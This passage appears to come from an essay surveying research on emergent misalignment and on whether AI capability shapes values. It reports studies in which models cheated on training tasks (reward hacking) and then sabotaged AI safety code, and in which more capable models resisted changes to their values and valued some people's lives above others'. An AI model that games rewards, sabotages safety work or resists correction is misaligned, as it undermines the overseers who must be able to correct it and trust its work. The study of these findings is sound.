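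It is less clear whether the effect grows with capability. Betley and colleagues found almost none of it in GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, and in their January 2026 *Nature* paper they reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models. But a small model can show the same effect if the training data are different. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters.

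Researchers at two AI companies have studied the same problem. At one of them, OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity inside the affected models that corresponded to a "misaligned persona", and reported that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. This gives some support to Garfinkel's view that developers can correct an AI's aims as they go along, though this kind of correction only works on faults they have noticed.

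MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied what happens when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks, a fault that can arise in ordinary training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from the company's own training where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The model behaved worse as it got better at earning the reward, the opposite of what someone who expects capability to improve values would predict. Because the researchers had told the model how to cheat, the 12% is not an estimate of how often ordinary models sabotage such work.

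Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked more directly for a relationship between capability and values. They asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. More capable models made more consistent choices, as Taylor's argument would suggest. Their preferences also resembled one another more closely, so capability and values were not statistically independent in these models.

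Not all of the shared preferences were good. Some models appeared to value the lives of people from some countries more than the lives of people from others, and the more capable models were more opposed to future changes in their values. The similarity may come more from training than from intelligence, because the leading models learn from much of the same text and their developers correct them in similar ways. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train equally capable models on very different material.

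The answers may also depend on how researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested several leading models on questions about cultural values and found that their stated preferences changed substantially with the question's format. A model that gives one answer on a numbered scale and another in a forced choice may not have a stable preference to measure.
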